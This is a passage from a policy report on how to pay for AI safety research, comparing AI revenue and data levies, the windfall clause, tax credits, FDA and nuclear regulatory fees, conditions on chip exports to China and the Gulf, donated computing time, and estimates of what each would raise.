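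A revenue charge also has gaps. Google can put AI answers in a search page that earns money from advertising, so someone must decide how much of that money came from AI. A bank that runs an open-weight model (one whose developer publishes the files) on its own computers buys no tokens, so there is no token sale to tax. The best open-weight models come from Chinese companies, so a high token tax in the United States could send some customers to Chinese models.

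### Training data

Supporters of charging for training data argue that it is fair, because developers trained their models on text and pictures that millions of people made, mostly without paying them. Raghavan and Schneier proposed an "AI Dividend" in Politico in 2023. Companies would pay a small fee for the output of models trained on public data, and every US resident would get an equal share of the money. Senftleben's *Generative AI and Author Remuneration* (2023), a legal article, instead proposes a levy on AI systems' literary and artistic output, with the money going to funds for human authors.

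Both proposals justify the charge by developers' use of data but calculate it from output. This is sensible because developers treat their training data as a trade secret, and the data is hard to count. The same article can appear on hundreds of websites, and a developer may use it once or ten times. Many developers now train partly on text that other models wrote. A levy per word would encourage more of that, and it isn't obvious that developers who do this owe the original authors any less.

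The case for using a data levy to fund safety research is also weak, because authors would reasonably say that the money is theirs.

### Profits

A tax on AI companies' profits would require the least new administration, because governments already tax corporate profits. It would also protect new competitors, because a company that is losing money would owe nothing. But a developer can report losses while training some of the most powerful models, because it spends so much on chips and staff. A research programme funded by the tax would get little from that developer in those years.

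Large companies can also shift profits to low-tax countries. A developer might place the rights to its model in a subsidiary in such a country and have its US business pay that subsidiary to use them. And to apply a special rate to AI profits, the tax office would have to separate them from other profits, which is close to impossible at a company like Microsoft or Google that puts AI into nearly everything it sells.

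### The windfall clause

O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues proposed a way to avoid both problems in *The Windfall Clause* (2020), a report from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. An AI company would promise to give away part of its profits if they ever became extraordinarily large. The clause counts all the company's profits, so nobody has to decide which ones came from AI. It measures them against gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year.

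The report offers these rates as an illustration. Each applies only to the slice of profit within its band, as with income tax:

| Annual profit as a share of world output | Share of that slice given away |
| --- | --- |
| Up to 0.1% | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

If world output is $120 trillion, the first $120 billion of a company's profit is exempt. A company that earned $220 billion would give away 1% of the remaining $100 billion, or $1 billion. One that earned $2.4 trillion would give away about $251 billion, nearly all of it from the 20% band.

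Those thresholds seemed remote in 2020, but Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, has since passed the lowest. It earned about $132 billion in 2025, slightly more than 0.1% of that year's world output, and would have owed around $150 million under the illustrative rates.

The proposal argues that committing to the clause costs a company least before anyone knows who will win. A company that thinks it has a small chance of enormous profits can promise part of them at little expected cost and gain goodwill now. The proposal also argues that American company law gives directors enough freedom to make such a promise, since courts rarely second-guess gifts that could plausibly benefit the business.

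The promise is also hard to trust because it costs so little to make. A company earning a tenth of world output would be more powerful than most governments, and a contract might not restrain it. Its shareholders would stand to save hundreds of billions of dollars by finding a way out. The companies least willing to share would not sign at all.

OpenAI's history is the closest thing to a test. In 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money, with anything above the cap going to the nonprofit that controlled it. In October 2025, before the cap had limited anyone's returns, OpenAI replaced this structure with ordinary shares. The nonprofit received a stake of about 26%, then worth roughly $130 billion, and said it would initially commit $25 billion to health and to making society more resilient to AI. The nonprofit may be better off with a definite stake than with a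 claim on profits that might never arrive. Still, investors got the cap removed once they had a realistic chance of reaching it.

No leading developer is known to have signed a windfall clause. The Windfall Trust, a newer nonprofit, works on the broader question of how the public could share in the gains from AI.

The larger problem with funding AI safety research through a windfall clause is timing. The clause pays out most after a company has built systems that transform the economy, but the research would have to be done before then. This makes the clause a poor substitute for an appropriation, though that isn't a flaw in the original proposal, which was about sharing benefits.

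### A tax credit instead of a charge

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington advocacy group, has proposed a 25% tax credit for safety research. A developer that spent $100 million on qualifying work would pay $25 million less in tax. The government would give up revenue, and the developer would choose the research.

How much extra research the credit buys depends on what the developer would have spent anyway. If it would have spent $80 million without the credit, the government has paid $25 million for $20 million of extra research. If it would have spent only $50 million, the government has paid the same $25 million for $50 million of extra research. A credit that applied only to increases in spending would waste less, though companies could then time their projects to make the increases look larger.

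Defining safety research is harder still. Training a model to follow instructions makes it both easier to control and a better product, so a company could describe much of its ordinary work as safety. Chen, Liu and colleagues measured this kind of relabelling in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (2021). Chinese firms got a lower tax rate if their research spending passed a set share of sales, and unusually many reported spending just above that threshold. About a quarter of the reported increase in research spending was relabelled administrative costs. Safety research is harder to define than research in general, so a credit for it might lead to more relabelling.

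A tax credit would support safety work where the best models and most of the computing power are, and the money wouldn't pass through an agency whose budget a hostile administration could cut. But a developer with no taxable profit couldn't use the credit right away unless the government paid it out in cash. The credit also wouldn't help outside researchers who check the developers' claims.

### What fees did to drug regulation

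Before 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had too few staff to review new drugs promptly, and companies and patients complained. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act let the FDA charge companies for reviews, and in return the agency agreed to review deadlines. A company now pays about $4.7 million to submit a new drug with clinical data, whether or not the FDA approves it. Fees of all kinds fund nearly half of the agency's budget and roughly two-thirds of its spending on human drugs.

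GAO found in 2002 that the median approval time for standard new drugs had fallen from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001. A before-and-after comparison can't show that the fees caused the whole drop, but they paid for hundreds of extra reviewers, which probably made a substantial difference.

The evidence on safety is more mixed. In the same report, GAO found that companies withdrew, for safety reasons, 3.1% of the drugs approved in the eight years before the fees and 3.5% of those approved in the eight years after. With so few withdrawals, that difference could easily be due to chance.

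*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a review deadline with drugs it approved at other times. The odds of a later safety withdrawal were 5.5 times as high for the first group, but the margin of error was very wide, from 1.3 to 27.8 times, and FDA analysts disputed some of the data. A 2012 study by Carpenter and colleagues also found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline.

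Defenders of the fee law reply that slow approval also kills people. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues estimated in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008) that quicker access to drugs under the law had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. They estimated that drugs later withdrawn had taken at most about 56,000 years of life, even if the law is blamed for all of that harm. On those figures, the fees were clearly worth it, even if Carpenter is right about the deadlines.

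That defence carries over poorly to AI. A patient who waits a year for a cancer drug may die, while delaying a new AI model by a few months usually does much less harm, and a mistake could hurt many people who never used the model. The drug evidence also suggests that any harm came from the deadlines. A legislature could charge developers for safety testing without promising them a deadline, though they would ask for one. The FDA negotiates its performance goals with the industry every five years, before Congress renews the fees, and the companies have a strong position in those talks because the agency could lose so much of its budget.

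To keep the fees from replacing public funding, the law also lets the FDA collect them only if it keeps spending a minimum amount of ordinary public money on drug reviews. This worked, but GAO found that the agency protected its drug reviews partly by taking resources from its other activities.

### Nuclear fees and the research they pay for

Since the 1991 fiscal year, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has had to recover most or nearly all of its budget from the companies it regulates. It charges an hourly fee for work on a particular application or plant ($318 in the 2025 fiscal year) and an annual fee for general costs such as writing rules and doing research. The annual fee for an operating reactor is more than $5 million.

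The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has an office for safety research, which studies topics such as how reactor materials age and how accidents unfold. Reactor owners pay for this research through annual fees, even though it isn't a service to any one of them. The arrangement depends on Congress having clearly authorised the fees, and on the research helping the commission to regulate. A law could give an AI regulator the same power, and research into how to tell whether a model is hiding its abilities would surely help it regulate. However, Congress must still approve the commission's budget each year, so the fees repay the Treasury but don't free the commission from needing that vote.

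Critics say hourly billing penalizes new designs, because the first company to propose an unusual reactor pays for the time the commission's staff spend learning about it. Congress accepted part of this argument in 2024 and told the commission to charge developers of advanced reactors less. The lower rate is $148 an hour, so a review that takes 100,000 staff hours costs these developers $14.8 million instead of $31.8 million.

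Fees were never the main expense, though. GAO estimated in 2015 that developing a reactor design and getting it certified could cost $1 billion to $2 billion, including $50 million to $75 million in commission fees. Most of the rest went on design and testing, some of it to satisfy the commission. The fees' effect on the commission's speed is hard to isolate because nearly every reactor developer faced them at once and the safety rules changed over the same period.

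Industry influence on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission is easier to document than to attribute to fees. In 2001 the commission let the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio postpone a shutdown for inspection, and workers later found that acid had corroded a hole most of the way through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The commission's inspector general concluded that it had allowed the delay in large part to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown. But regulators funded entirely by taxes make similar mistakes, and the commission would have collected its annual fee from the plant whether or not it allowed the delay.

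Kisin and Manela's *Funding and Incentives of Regulators*, a working paper on US banks, tested more directly whether fees make regulators more lenient. It used irregularities in the fee schedule to separate the effect of a bank's fees from that of its size, and found that banks whose fees mattered more to their regulator got gentler supervision. An AI regulator would be more exposed to this problem than a bank regulator, since it might have only five or ten fee payers.

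New York's method reduces this risk because the total charged depends on the office's costs. If one developer left the state, the others would have to cover its share, and the office would lose no funding. The remaining developers would dislike this, as nuclear reactor owners did when other reactors closed. Those owners complained about paying for a commission that wasn't shrinking as fast as their industry, and in 2019 Congress capped the annual fee for each operating reactor.

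## Can buyers and sellers pay with commitments instead of money?

The US government already grants access to AI chips partly in return for commitments other than money, such as testing, security or investment. None of these commitments funds AI safety research, and officials can't reliably check several of them. Requiring chip sellers to give safety researchers computing time would help more directly, but it would raise some of the same legal questions as a fee.

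| Condition | Can officials check it? | What it adds | Pays for safety research? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent chip tests | Yes | Confirms speed and memory | No |
| Screening of customers in China | Hardly | Little | No |
| Cap on sales to China | Yes, from sales records | A limit that officials can waive | No |
| No delay to US orders | Hardly | Little | No |
| First refusal for US buyers | Fairly well | Something, when chips are short | No |
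| Location checks | Yes, if the chip itself responds | Makes smuggling harder | No |
| Investment in the United States | Poorly, without published targets | Unclear | Not so far |
| AI regulation in the importing country | Partly, through inspections | Potentially a lot | Indirectly |
| Donated computing time | Yes, from usage logs | Depends on what firms already give | Yes, in kind |

### The H200 conditions

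CNAS called the safeguards in the January 2026 rule on H200 sales to China "almost entirely unenforceable", which fairly describes two of the four main conditions.

The testing condition is enforceable, because the laboratory chooses its own sample from each batch and can't have a financial interest in the sale. But it has little to do with AI safety, since a chip can pass every test and still run a dangerous model. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) described the tests in its press release as verifying "performance and security", while the rule itself lists measurements such as processing speed and memory.

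Customer screening is much harder to enforce. The exporter must describe the buyer's screening procedures and physical security. If the buyer offers AI as a service, the exporter must also verify the buyer's commitment not to transfer model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) without disclosure, according to Mayer Brown.

CNAS gives several reasons to doubt such promises. A buyer can pass chips to someone else once they are in China, or act as a front from the start. Researchers found in late 2024 that Huawei had probably used the company Sophgo to obtain nearly three million processors from TSMC. Chinese law also requires companies to help the military, so Alibaba could hardly report a customer that the Communist Party wanted to protect.

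Exporters also can't easily identify military suppliers from their ownership. Nearly three-quarters of the organisations that won several AI contracts from the Chinese military were civilian firms that reported no state ownership, according to research cited by CNAS. Even an official warning doesn't necessarily stop a sale. The US Defense Department lists Tencent as a Chinese military company (Khawam, 2026, *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*), yet Tencent was one of the first two companies known to receive H200s.

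These problems extend beyond the H200. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that export controls assume governments can check how buyers use chips after a sale, detect diversion through other countries and block access through the cloud. The controls don't give governments any of these abilities.

The promise not to delay US orders is also hard to check, because BIS would have to work out which chips TSMC would have made, and for whom, without the Chinese order. The promise also doesn't protect buyers in allied countries.

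By contrast, the volume cap uses figures from Nvidia's own sales records. CNAS estimates that Nvidia had sold about two million H200s, 85% of them in the United States, so a cap of 50% of US sales would allow about 850,000 for China. BIS had approved nearly 580,000 by the end of May 2026, about two-thirds of that. The cap's weakness is instead that the administration can change the rule or approve sales above the limit whenever it likes.

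Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the conditions in February 2026, telling Congress that Nvidia "must live with" them. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, would ban AI chip sales to China entirely. Khawam quotes his view that no policy on these sales can be "simultaneously permissive, implementable, enforceable, and protective of US national security".

### Priority for American buyers

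The Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence (GAIN AI) Act would have made exporters offer their chips to Americans first. Under the Senate's 2025 version, a company that wanted to sell advanced chips to China or about two dozen other countries would have had to give public notice and let US buyers buy the chips instead. It would also have had to certify that it had no backlog of American orders and couldn't reasonably foresee the sale causing one within 12 months.

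Supporters argued that American startups and universities shouldn't have to wait behind Chinese technology companies for scarce American chips. Amazon and Microsoft, which buy enormous numbers of chips, reportedly backed the bill too. The H200 rule relies on Nvidia to certify that nobody is waiting. The bill's main advantage is that it would have given US buyers a practical way to object, because an American company that was waiting could have seen the notice and claimed the chips.

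Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025) objects that the act would lower the price of American chips. If ByteDance spent months negotiating for 10,000 chips, knowing that an American company could take them at the last minute, it might offer less or negotiate with Huawei instead. Foreign chipmakers could also use the public notices to see what their American competitors were about to sell.

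Brookings also criticises the act's definition of a backlog, which depends on "commercially standard" delivery times. Regulators might decide that a cautious firm had a backlog because it quoted long delivery times. They could also easily decide, with hindsight, that a firm should have foreseen a shortage.

Brookings, which discloses donations from Amazon and Microsoft, adds that American AI companies were short of electricity rather than chips. That weakens Brookings' first objection, because if American companies couldn't power more chips, they would seldom have used their right to buy, and Chinese buyers would have had less reason to fear losing a deal. The act would then have had little effect, good or bad. It would have mattered more in 2026, when Nvidia had more orders than it could fill, though mainly for chips newer than the H200.

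The bill passed the Senate in 2025 as part of the annual defence bill, but negotiators dropped it from the final text after the White House and Nvidia lobbied against it, according to Khawam. The H200 rule later required exporters to certify that they wouldn't delay US orders, which is a weaker version of the same idea.

### Checking where the chips are

The Chip Security Act would require exporters to equip advanced chips with a way to tell whether anyone has diverted them. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, estimates that smugglers diverted 140,000 advanced chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, to China in 2024. The group says location checks don't require a kill switch or hardware changes.

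The best-developed method for checking a chip's location measures how long the chip takes to reply to a message. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the server is in Singapore, a chip just across the border in Malaysia can reply within about a millisecond. A chip in Shanghai, some 3,800 kilometres away, would need at least 38 milliseconds for the round trip, and a smuggler could lengthen that time but not shorten it.

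In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, considers a chip's reply time harder to fake than satellite positioning or internet addresses. Belfield says a chip diverted from Europe to China would take a few microseconds longer to reply. The real delay would be thousands of times longer than that, which makes it easier to detect. A congested network could still make an honest customer's chip look too far away, so a slow reply would justify an investigation but wouldn't prove smuggling.

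The Semiconductor Industry Association opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia, one of its members, seems to have been more confident in private. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsors the bill, said the company's representatives had told him "yeah, of course we can do this". The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment.

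The bill's wording may matter more than the technology, because it lets the Commerce Department choose among several methods, including inspections, company statements and signals from the chip. If the department accepted company statements, the bill would add little to the certificates the department already collects.

In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, points out that the version a House committee passed in March 2026 calls for "periodic" inspections, which needn't be random. A smuggler with advance notice could prepare before the inspectors arrived. Rehman also objects to the deadlines. Basic checks would be due within a year of enactment, up from 180 days in the original bill. Stronger checks might take four years, and the department could decide not to require them.

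Congress may settle this soon. On 3 December, Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported that the chair of the Senate banking committee had endorsed a group of bills to tighten controls on chip sales to China. Five days later, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill. The House's bill includes the Chip Security Act, and Congress was on track to pass the new controls within days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), which cites Bloomberg.

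The AI OVERWATCH Act, which is in the same bill, could make the H200 conditions irrelevant. The version that a House committee approved in January 2026 would cancel existing licences for such chips and give Congress 30 days to block each new one. It would also create its own in-kind condition by letting American cloud companies send chips to most other countries without some of the usual licences, provided they kept ownership and control of the chips and met security standards. US officials can check those commitments more easily than a promise by Alibaba, because they can inspect and punish an American company.

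Location checks make existing controls harder to evade, and Rehman suggests that records of where chips are could one day help verify an international treaty on AI. But the checks don't show who is renting a chip or what model it is running, and they don't fund any research into making models safer.

### What the Gulf states promised and delivered

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia have obtained advanced American chips through agreements that combine investment, security and diplomacy. In May 2025 the UAE signed an AI cooperation framework with the United States that committed it to match its AI investments at home with investments in American AI infrastructure. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42, an Emirati AI company, and Humain, a Saudi one, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips if they met security and reporting requirements.

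The UAE got much better terms in July 2026. BIS let the UAE government, two Emirati AI companies and approved American companies operating in the country buy advanced chips without individual licences. The two Emirati companies are G42 and Core42 (Freifeld 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). Other companies in the UAE still need a licence or BIS's approval.

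The two companies accepted an unusual condition. They must become US companies by 6 April 2027 or apply to keep their status, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). Officials can easily check whether they have met this condition, though the companies wouldn't necessarily lose access if they missed the deadline. BIS also has an export control officer in the UAE and credits the country with a strong system for controlling sensitive goods.

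It is much harder to tell how much of the investment has arrived. The UAE "reaffirmed" its commitment to matching investments, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), which gives no amounts. In October the Emirati ambassador said a wider plan to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States was ahead of its first-year targets, but didn't disclose the targets or an itemised total, according to EconoTimes' *UAE Says $1.4 Trillion U.S. Investment Plan Is Ahead* (2026). The plan would average $140 billion a year over ten years, roughly a quarter of the UAE's annual economic output.

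The UAE was already a major investor in the United States, so some of this money would probably have come anyway. A sovereign wealth fund that buys shares in an American data-centre company keeps the asset and expects a return, so it may be making an ordinary investment.

Investment was also only part of the bargain. BIS cited the UAE's support in the war with Iran as a reason for the country's new status, and Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips* (2026) described the chips as a reward for that support. If a future administration asked for safety research as well, it might drop that demand in return for military help or a larger investment.

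In Saudi Arabia, the visible results are mostly data centres. AMD's chips were serving Humain's customers by the end of August 2026, according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that in October Humain announced plans for up to 84 megawatts of additional Nvidia capacity, including 50 megawatts for an unnamed American customer. These announcements don't reserve any of the capacity for safety research.

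### Chips only for countries that regulate AI

Belfield proposes using access to chips to make AI development safer. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", member countries would export large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries that an international agency had found to be regulating frontier AI properly. The agreement is modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members may send nuclear material only to countries that accept international safeguards.

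The agreement would begin with a register of advanced chips, followed by random audits, then security features on the chips, and finally a refusal to supply countries that hadn't joined. Few countries would need to take part at first, because the key suppliers are concentrated in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Buyers also can't rely on stockpiled chips for long, because new generations soon make them uncompetitive.

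Whether a country joins depends on what chips it can get elsewhere. Suppose chips from member countries are worth $3 billion a year to its economy, and regulating AI to the agency's standard costs it $0.5 billion. Joining is then worth $2.5 billion. The country should join if the best chips it can get elsewhere are worth $1 billion, but refuse if Chinese chips improve until they are worth $2.7 billion.

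In 2026 China was a poor alternative supplier, because its factories couldn't meet demand at home. That could change if China overcomes its shortage of high-bandwidth memory. CNAS also warns that selling China even better American chips might leave it with enough capacity to export AI infrastructure. Those sales could therefore raise money through fees but weaken other countries' incentive to accept safety rules. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) adds that if demand falls and chips become plentiful, import limits may be impossible to enforce and only alienate the countries they cover.

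A country could also rent computing power from a neighbour that had joined, or buy smuggled chips. Belfield wrote in September 2024 that most assessments considered smuggling small and insignificant. That view is hard to maintain given the later estimate that Feith cited.

The suppliers may be the greatest difficulty. Belfield expected that the UAE and Saudi Arabia might resent limits on their access to chips while they lacked effective AI regulation, but the United States approved large sales to both without requiring such regulation. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 came closer to Belfield's idea. It capped most countries' chip purchases but, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), offered streamlined access for pre-approved data centres. However, the rule was mainly about security and was short-lived.

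If the suppliers did hold together, the agreement could create steady demand for safety testing. Each importing country would need people to evaluate frontier models and inspect data centres. Its government would probably have to pay them, so much of the cost would fall on yearly appropriations.

### Donated computing time

Safety researchers outside the large AI companies often lack computing power, which chip sellers and their biggest customers could supply directly. Some already do so voluntarily. Amazon's cloud business offered up to £5 million in computing credits to the Alignment Project, a research fund that Britain's AI Security Institute launched in 2025. Nvidia promised $30 million in technology to an American pilot programme that gives academics access to AI computing.

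An export licence could turn such gifts into a requirement. Suppose BIS licensed 100,000 H200s for China on condition that Nvidia lend another 1,000 to safety researchers. At $25,000 each, the 1,000 chips would sell for $25 million. At Nvidia's usual gross margin of about 71%, they would cost about $7 million to make, but Nvidia would lose $25 million in revenue if it could have sold them elsewhere.

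A thousand chips running all year would provide nearly 9 million chip-hours. That is far too little to train a frontier model, since a training run at New York's threshold of 10^26 operations would take those chips about eight years. But it would be enough to test open-weight models and run many smaller experiments. Someone would still have to pay for a building, more than a megawatt of electricity and the researchers' salaries. Some research also needs access to the inner workings of companies' private models, which a chip seller can't provide.

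Officials could check this condition more easily than most, because the data centre's logs would record who used the chips and for how long. It would be harder to establish that the donated chips were additional, since Nvidia could count those it already gives to universities. The condition would therefore need to require more than Nvidia's previous donations. It would also need to define safety research narrowly, or the chips might be used to train ordinary commercial models.

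A commitment to give away chips may be illegal if the gift grows with exports, because a court could treat it as an export tax paid in chips or as a fee for the licence. The safest version would be a general requirement, enacted by Congress, that applied equally to chips sold in the US.

Foreign buyers could make a similar contribution without paying the US government anything. Humain's planned expansion would add about 27,000 processors, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026). By setting aside one per cent of them, Humain would give researchers about 270 processors, all newer than the H200, in a data centre it would already be building and powering.

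## How much would these charges raise, and how steadily?

The 25% tariff on chips like the H200 had raised up to $955 million by early November 2026, nearly all of it since May. It may raise almost nothing in the months after that, because Nvidia has stopped shipping the chips to China. A 0.1% levy on everything Nvidia sells would raise about $420 million in its current financial year, with at least $80 million in every quarter. Either sum is several times the yearly budget of Britain's AI Security Institute, so the timing of the money matters more to a research programme than the amount.

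### Receipts so far

No agency has published how much the government has earned from chip sales to China. The closest figure comes from Customs and Border Protection's trade statistics, which list $955 million in duty assessed on this class of chips through early November, according to *Trump got up to $1 billion from his Nvidia deal* (Taylor, 2026). Taylor, a former homeland security official and prominent critic of Trump, attributes $600 million to $820 million of that to Nvidia's disclosed sales.

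Taylor doesn't show the calculation, but the range is about right. The duty on Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales in the quarter to October would be at most $600 million. The quarter before would add at most $240 million, since BigGo Finance puts Nvidia's H200 sales to China at under 1% of data-centre revenue. The remaining duty could have come from AMD's MI325X, from American buyers who didn't qualify for an exemption, or from H200s that had entered the country for testing and not yet been sold.

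At a 25% rate, the $955 million in duty implies imports worth $3.8 billion. That is about 150,000 H200s if customs valued each chip at an assumed sale price of $25,000, or about 600,000 if it used something close to Nvidia's production cost, perhaps $6,300. The second figure matches the number of chips reportedly stuck in Hong Kong, though this may well be a coincidence. If customs did use the lower value, the charge is only about 6% of the sale price, and future sales would raise a quarter of what the 25% rate suggests.

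### Three cases for future receipts

The table shows receipts if customs taxes a chip's full sale price, and if it taxes 60% of that price. The second case would apply if, for example, Nvidia bought a finished chip for $15,000 and sold it for $25,000, and customs taxed the $15,000.

| Case | Taxed sales | Duty on full price | Duty on 60% of price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sales stay at zero | None | Nothing | Nothing |
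| One quarter a year like the one to October 2026 | $2.4 billion a year | $600 million a year | $360 million a year |
| All 580,000 licensed H200s arrive | $14.5 billion, once | $3.6 billion, once | $2.2 billion, once |

The best guess for near-term revenue from these charges is zero, because Nvidia has left the affected sales out of its forecast and Congress may soon cancel the existing licences.

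The middle case, $600 million, would still be a lot of money for AI safety research. It would fund Britain's institute for four and a half years at about £100 million ($134 million) a year. It is also 60 times what Congress set aside for the American institute in 2024, and 15 times what Coefficient Giving expected to spend through its 2025 call for technical proposals.

The last case would raise enough to fund the British institute for 27 years, but only if Beijing admitted nearly three times its reported ceiling of 200,000 chips. At that ceiling, the charge would raise at most $1.25 billion. Some of the duty in the last two cases may already be counted in the $955 million, because it is due when chips enter the United States, not when they reach China.

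In theory, the charges could raise much more. Cameron reports that Huang told the House committees the Chinese market Nvidia has left behind is worth about $100 billion a year, twice Huang's November 2025 estimate. A quarter of that is $25 billion. To collect it, Washington would have to license Blackwell chips and extend the tariff to them, Beijing would have to let them in, and Nvidia would have to win the whole market. The $25 billion therefore reflects Huang's ambitions more than the revenue Washington should expect.

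### Who bears the charge?

The importer pays the tariff, but it may be able to recover the money by raising its price. Nvidia's gross margin was 74.8% in the quarter to October, so if the H200 is typical, a $25,000 chip costs roughly $6,300 to make and would leave Nvidia $18,700 without the tariff. If the tariff applies to the sale price and Nvidia doesn't raise that price, it pays $6,250 and keeps $12,450. To pass on the whole tariff, Nvidia would have to raise the price to $33,300, because the tariff rises with the price.

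How much of the duty Nvidia can pass on to Chinese buyers depends on its other customers. Suppose someone in Texas would pay $23,000 for the same chip. Nvidia then has no reason to sell to a Chinese company for less than about $30,700, which leaves $23,000 after the duty, so the Chinese buyer bears most of the charge. If nobody else wants the chip, as was probably true of the H200s that Nvidia wrote down, Nvidia should accept a much lower price and absorb the duty.

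Chinese buyers could probably have paid more, since mainland resellers' asking prices for H200 servers in October 2026 came to more than $110,000 per chip, including the rest of the server. But the resellers kept that markup. Nvidia hasn't published what it charged Chinese customers, so we can't tell how it split the charge with them. Huang said he would have liked a lower rate, but that is weak evidence that Nvidia bore the charge, because a seller also loses when a higher price drives customers away.

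The government's net gain depends on who bears the charge. If Nvidia absorbs $600 million, its taxable profit falls by the same amount. At the 21% federal rate, it pays $126 million less in corporate tax, so the Treasury gains only $474 million. If Chinese buyers pay instead, this tax loss mostly disappears.

### Why a higher rate can raise less

Huang's claim that Nvidia could hardly have made a profit at a 50% charge is doubtful. But even if the sales had stayed profitable, a 50% charge could have raised less money than a 25% charge, because Nvidia could have forgone those sales if it had a better use for the chips.

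Say a Chinese company will pay $25,000 for an H200 and the best offer elsewhere is $15,000. At 25%, Nvidia keeps $18,750 from the Chinese sale before its own costs, so it sells to China and the government collects $6,250. At 50% it would keep $12,500, so it sells elsewhere and the government collects nothing. The highest rate at which Nvidia would still sell to China is 40%.

Real buyers differ, so sales would shrink gradually as the rate rises instead of vanishing at one rate. Doubling the rate from 25% to 50% raises more money only if more than half of the taxed sales survive. Cutting it from 25% to Huang's proposed 15% would avoid losing revenue only if sales rose by at least two-thirds.

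The rate probably made little difference to receipts in 2026, because Beijing's import limits held back far more sales than the price did. A government couldn't make its income from this charge steadier by changing the rate.

### A small levy on a broad base

A narrow charge and a broad one behave differently across the quarterly figures. The revenue column comes from Nvidia's results, and the forecast comes from Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026).

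| Quarter ending | Nvidia's total revenue | 0.1% levy | Licensed sales to China | 25% charge, at most |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2026 | $81.6 billion | $82 million | None | Nothing |
| July 2026 | $96.2 billion | $96 million | Under $1 billion | $240 million |
| October 2026 | $115.8 billion | $116 million | $2.4 billion | $600 million |
| January 2027 (forecast) | $130 billion | $130 million | None assumed | Nothing |

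Nvidia had forecast revenue of $108 billion for the October quarter, so a budget based on that forecast would have put the levy at $108 million, $8 million less than it would have raised. Nobody could have budgeted sensibly for the China charge, which rose from nothing to as much as $600 million in two quarters and then seems to have stopped.

The China charge still raised more over the year, up to $840 million against the levy's $424 million. A levy of 0.2% would have closed the gap. On a $25,000 chip that is $50, too little to deter a buyer, whereas the China charge of $6,250 might. Economists' usual rule of thumb is that the loss from worthwhile sales a tax prevents grows with the square of its rate, so a low rate on many sales causes a much smaller loss than a high rate on a few.

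Chip sales aren't always this strong. Nvidia's quarterly revenue fell by 28% in the middle of 2022, when demand for gaming cards collapsed, and income from a levy on that revenue would have fallen just as far. Spreading the levy over more companies would make its income steadier. Worldwide chip sales fell by about 12% in 2019 and 8% in 2023, and a research programme could survive drops of that size with modest savings.

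The Export Clause would bar such a levy on chips exported from the United States, but a levy on imports would raise similar sums. Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, reports that $143.2 billion of computer processing units entered the United States in the first half of 2026 with no meaningful payment of the 25% tariff, because of the exemption for data centres. A 0.1% charge on those imports would have raised $143 million in six months, slightly more than the British institute will get in a year.

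The administration has been considering a far heavier charge on the same imports. A review that could end the exemption was due on 1 July but was still unpublished in late August (Stan, *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*, 2026). CCIA, the technology industry's lobby group, estimates in *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026) that doing so would cost about $180 billion a year. That is two and a half times what a 25% duty on Hsiao's imports would total in a full year, so the estimate must include more goods or wider costs, and CCIA has an incentive to estimate high. Even a tenth of that amount would be far larger than any safety budget, so research needs don't justify a tariff anywhere near that size.

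A charge on computing power could be even steadier, because existing chips keep running when sales of new ones fall. A million chips in use all year run for 8.8 billion chip-hours, so a charge of one cent per chip-hour would raise $88 million. The charge might lead owners to retire their oldest chips a little sooner.

The government could also take a shareholding. Trump said in early December that he had thought about taking a stake in Nvidia, though Cameron cites a report that the White House hadn't yet raised this with the company. Nvidia now pays a quarterly dividend of 25 cents a share on roughly 24 billion shares, so a 1% stake would earn about $240 million a year. Dividends are usually steadier than sales to China, but the board can change them at will, and a year earlier Nvidia's quarterly dividend was one cent a share.

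### Five years of salaries

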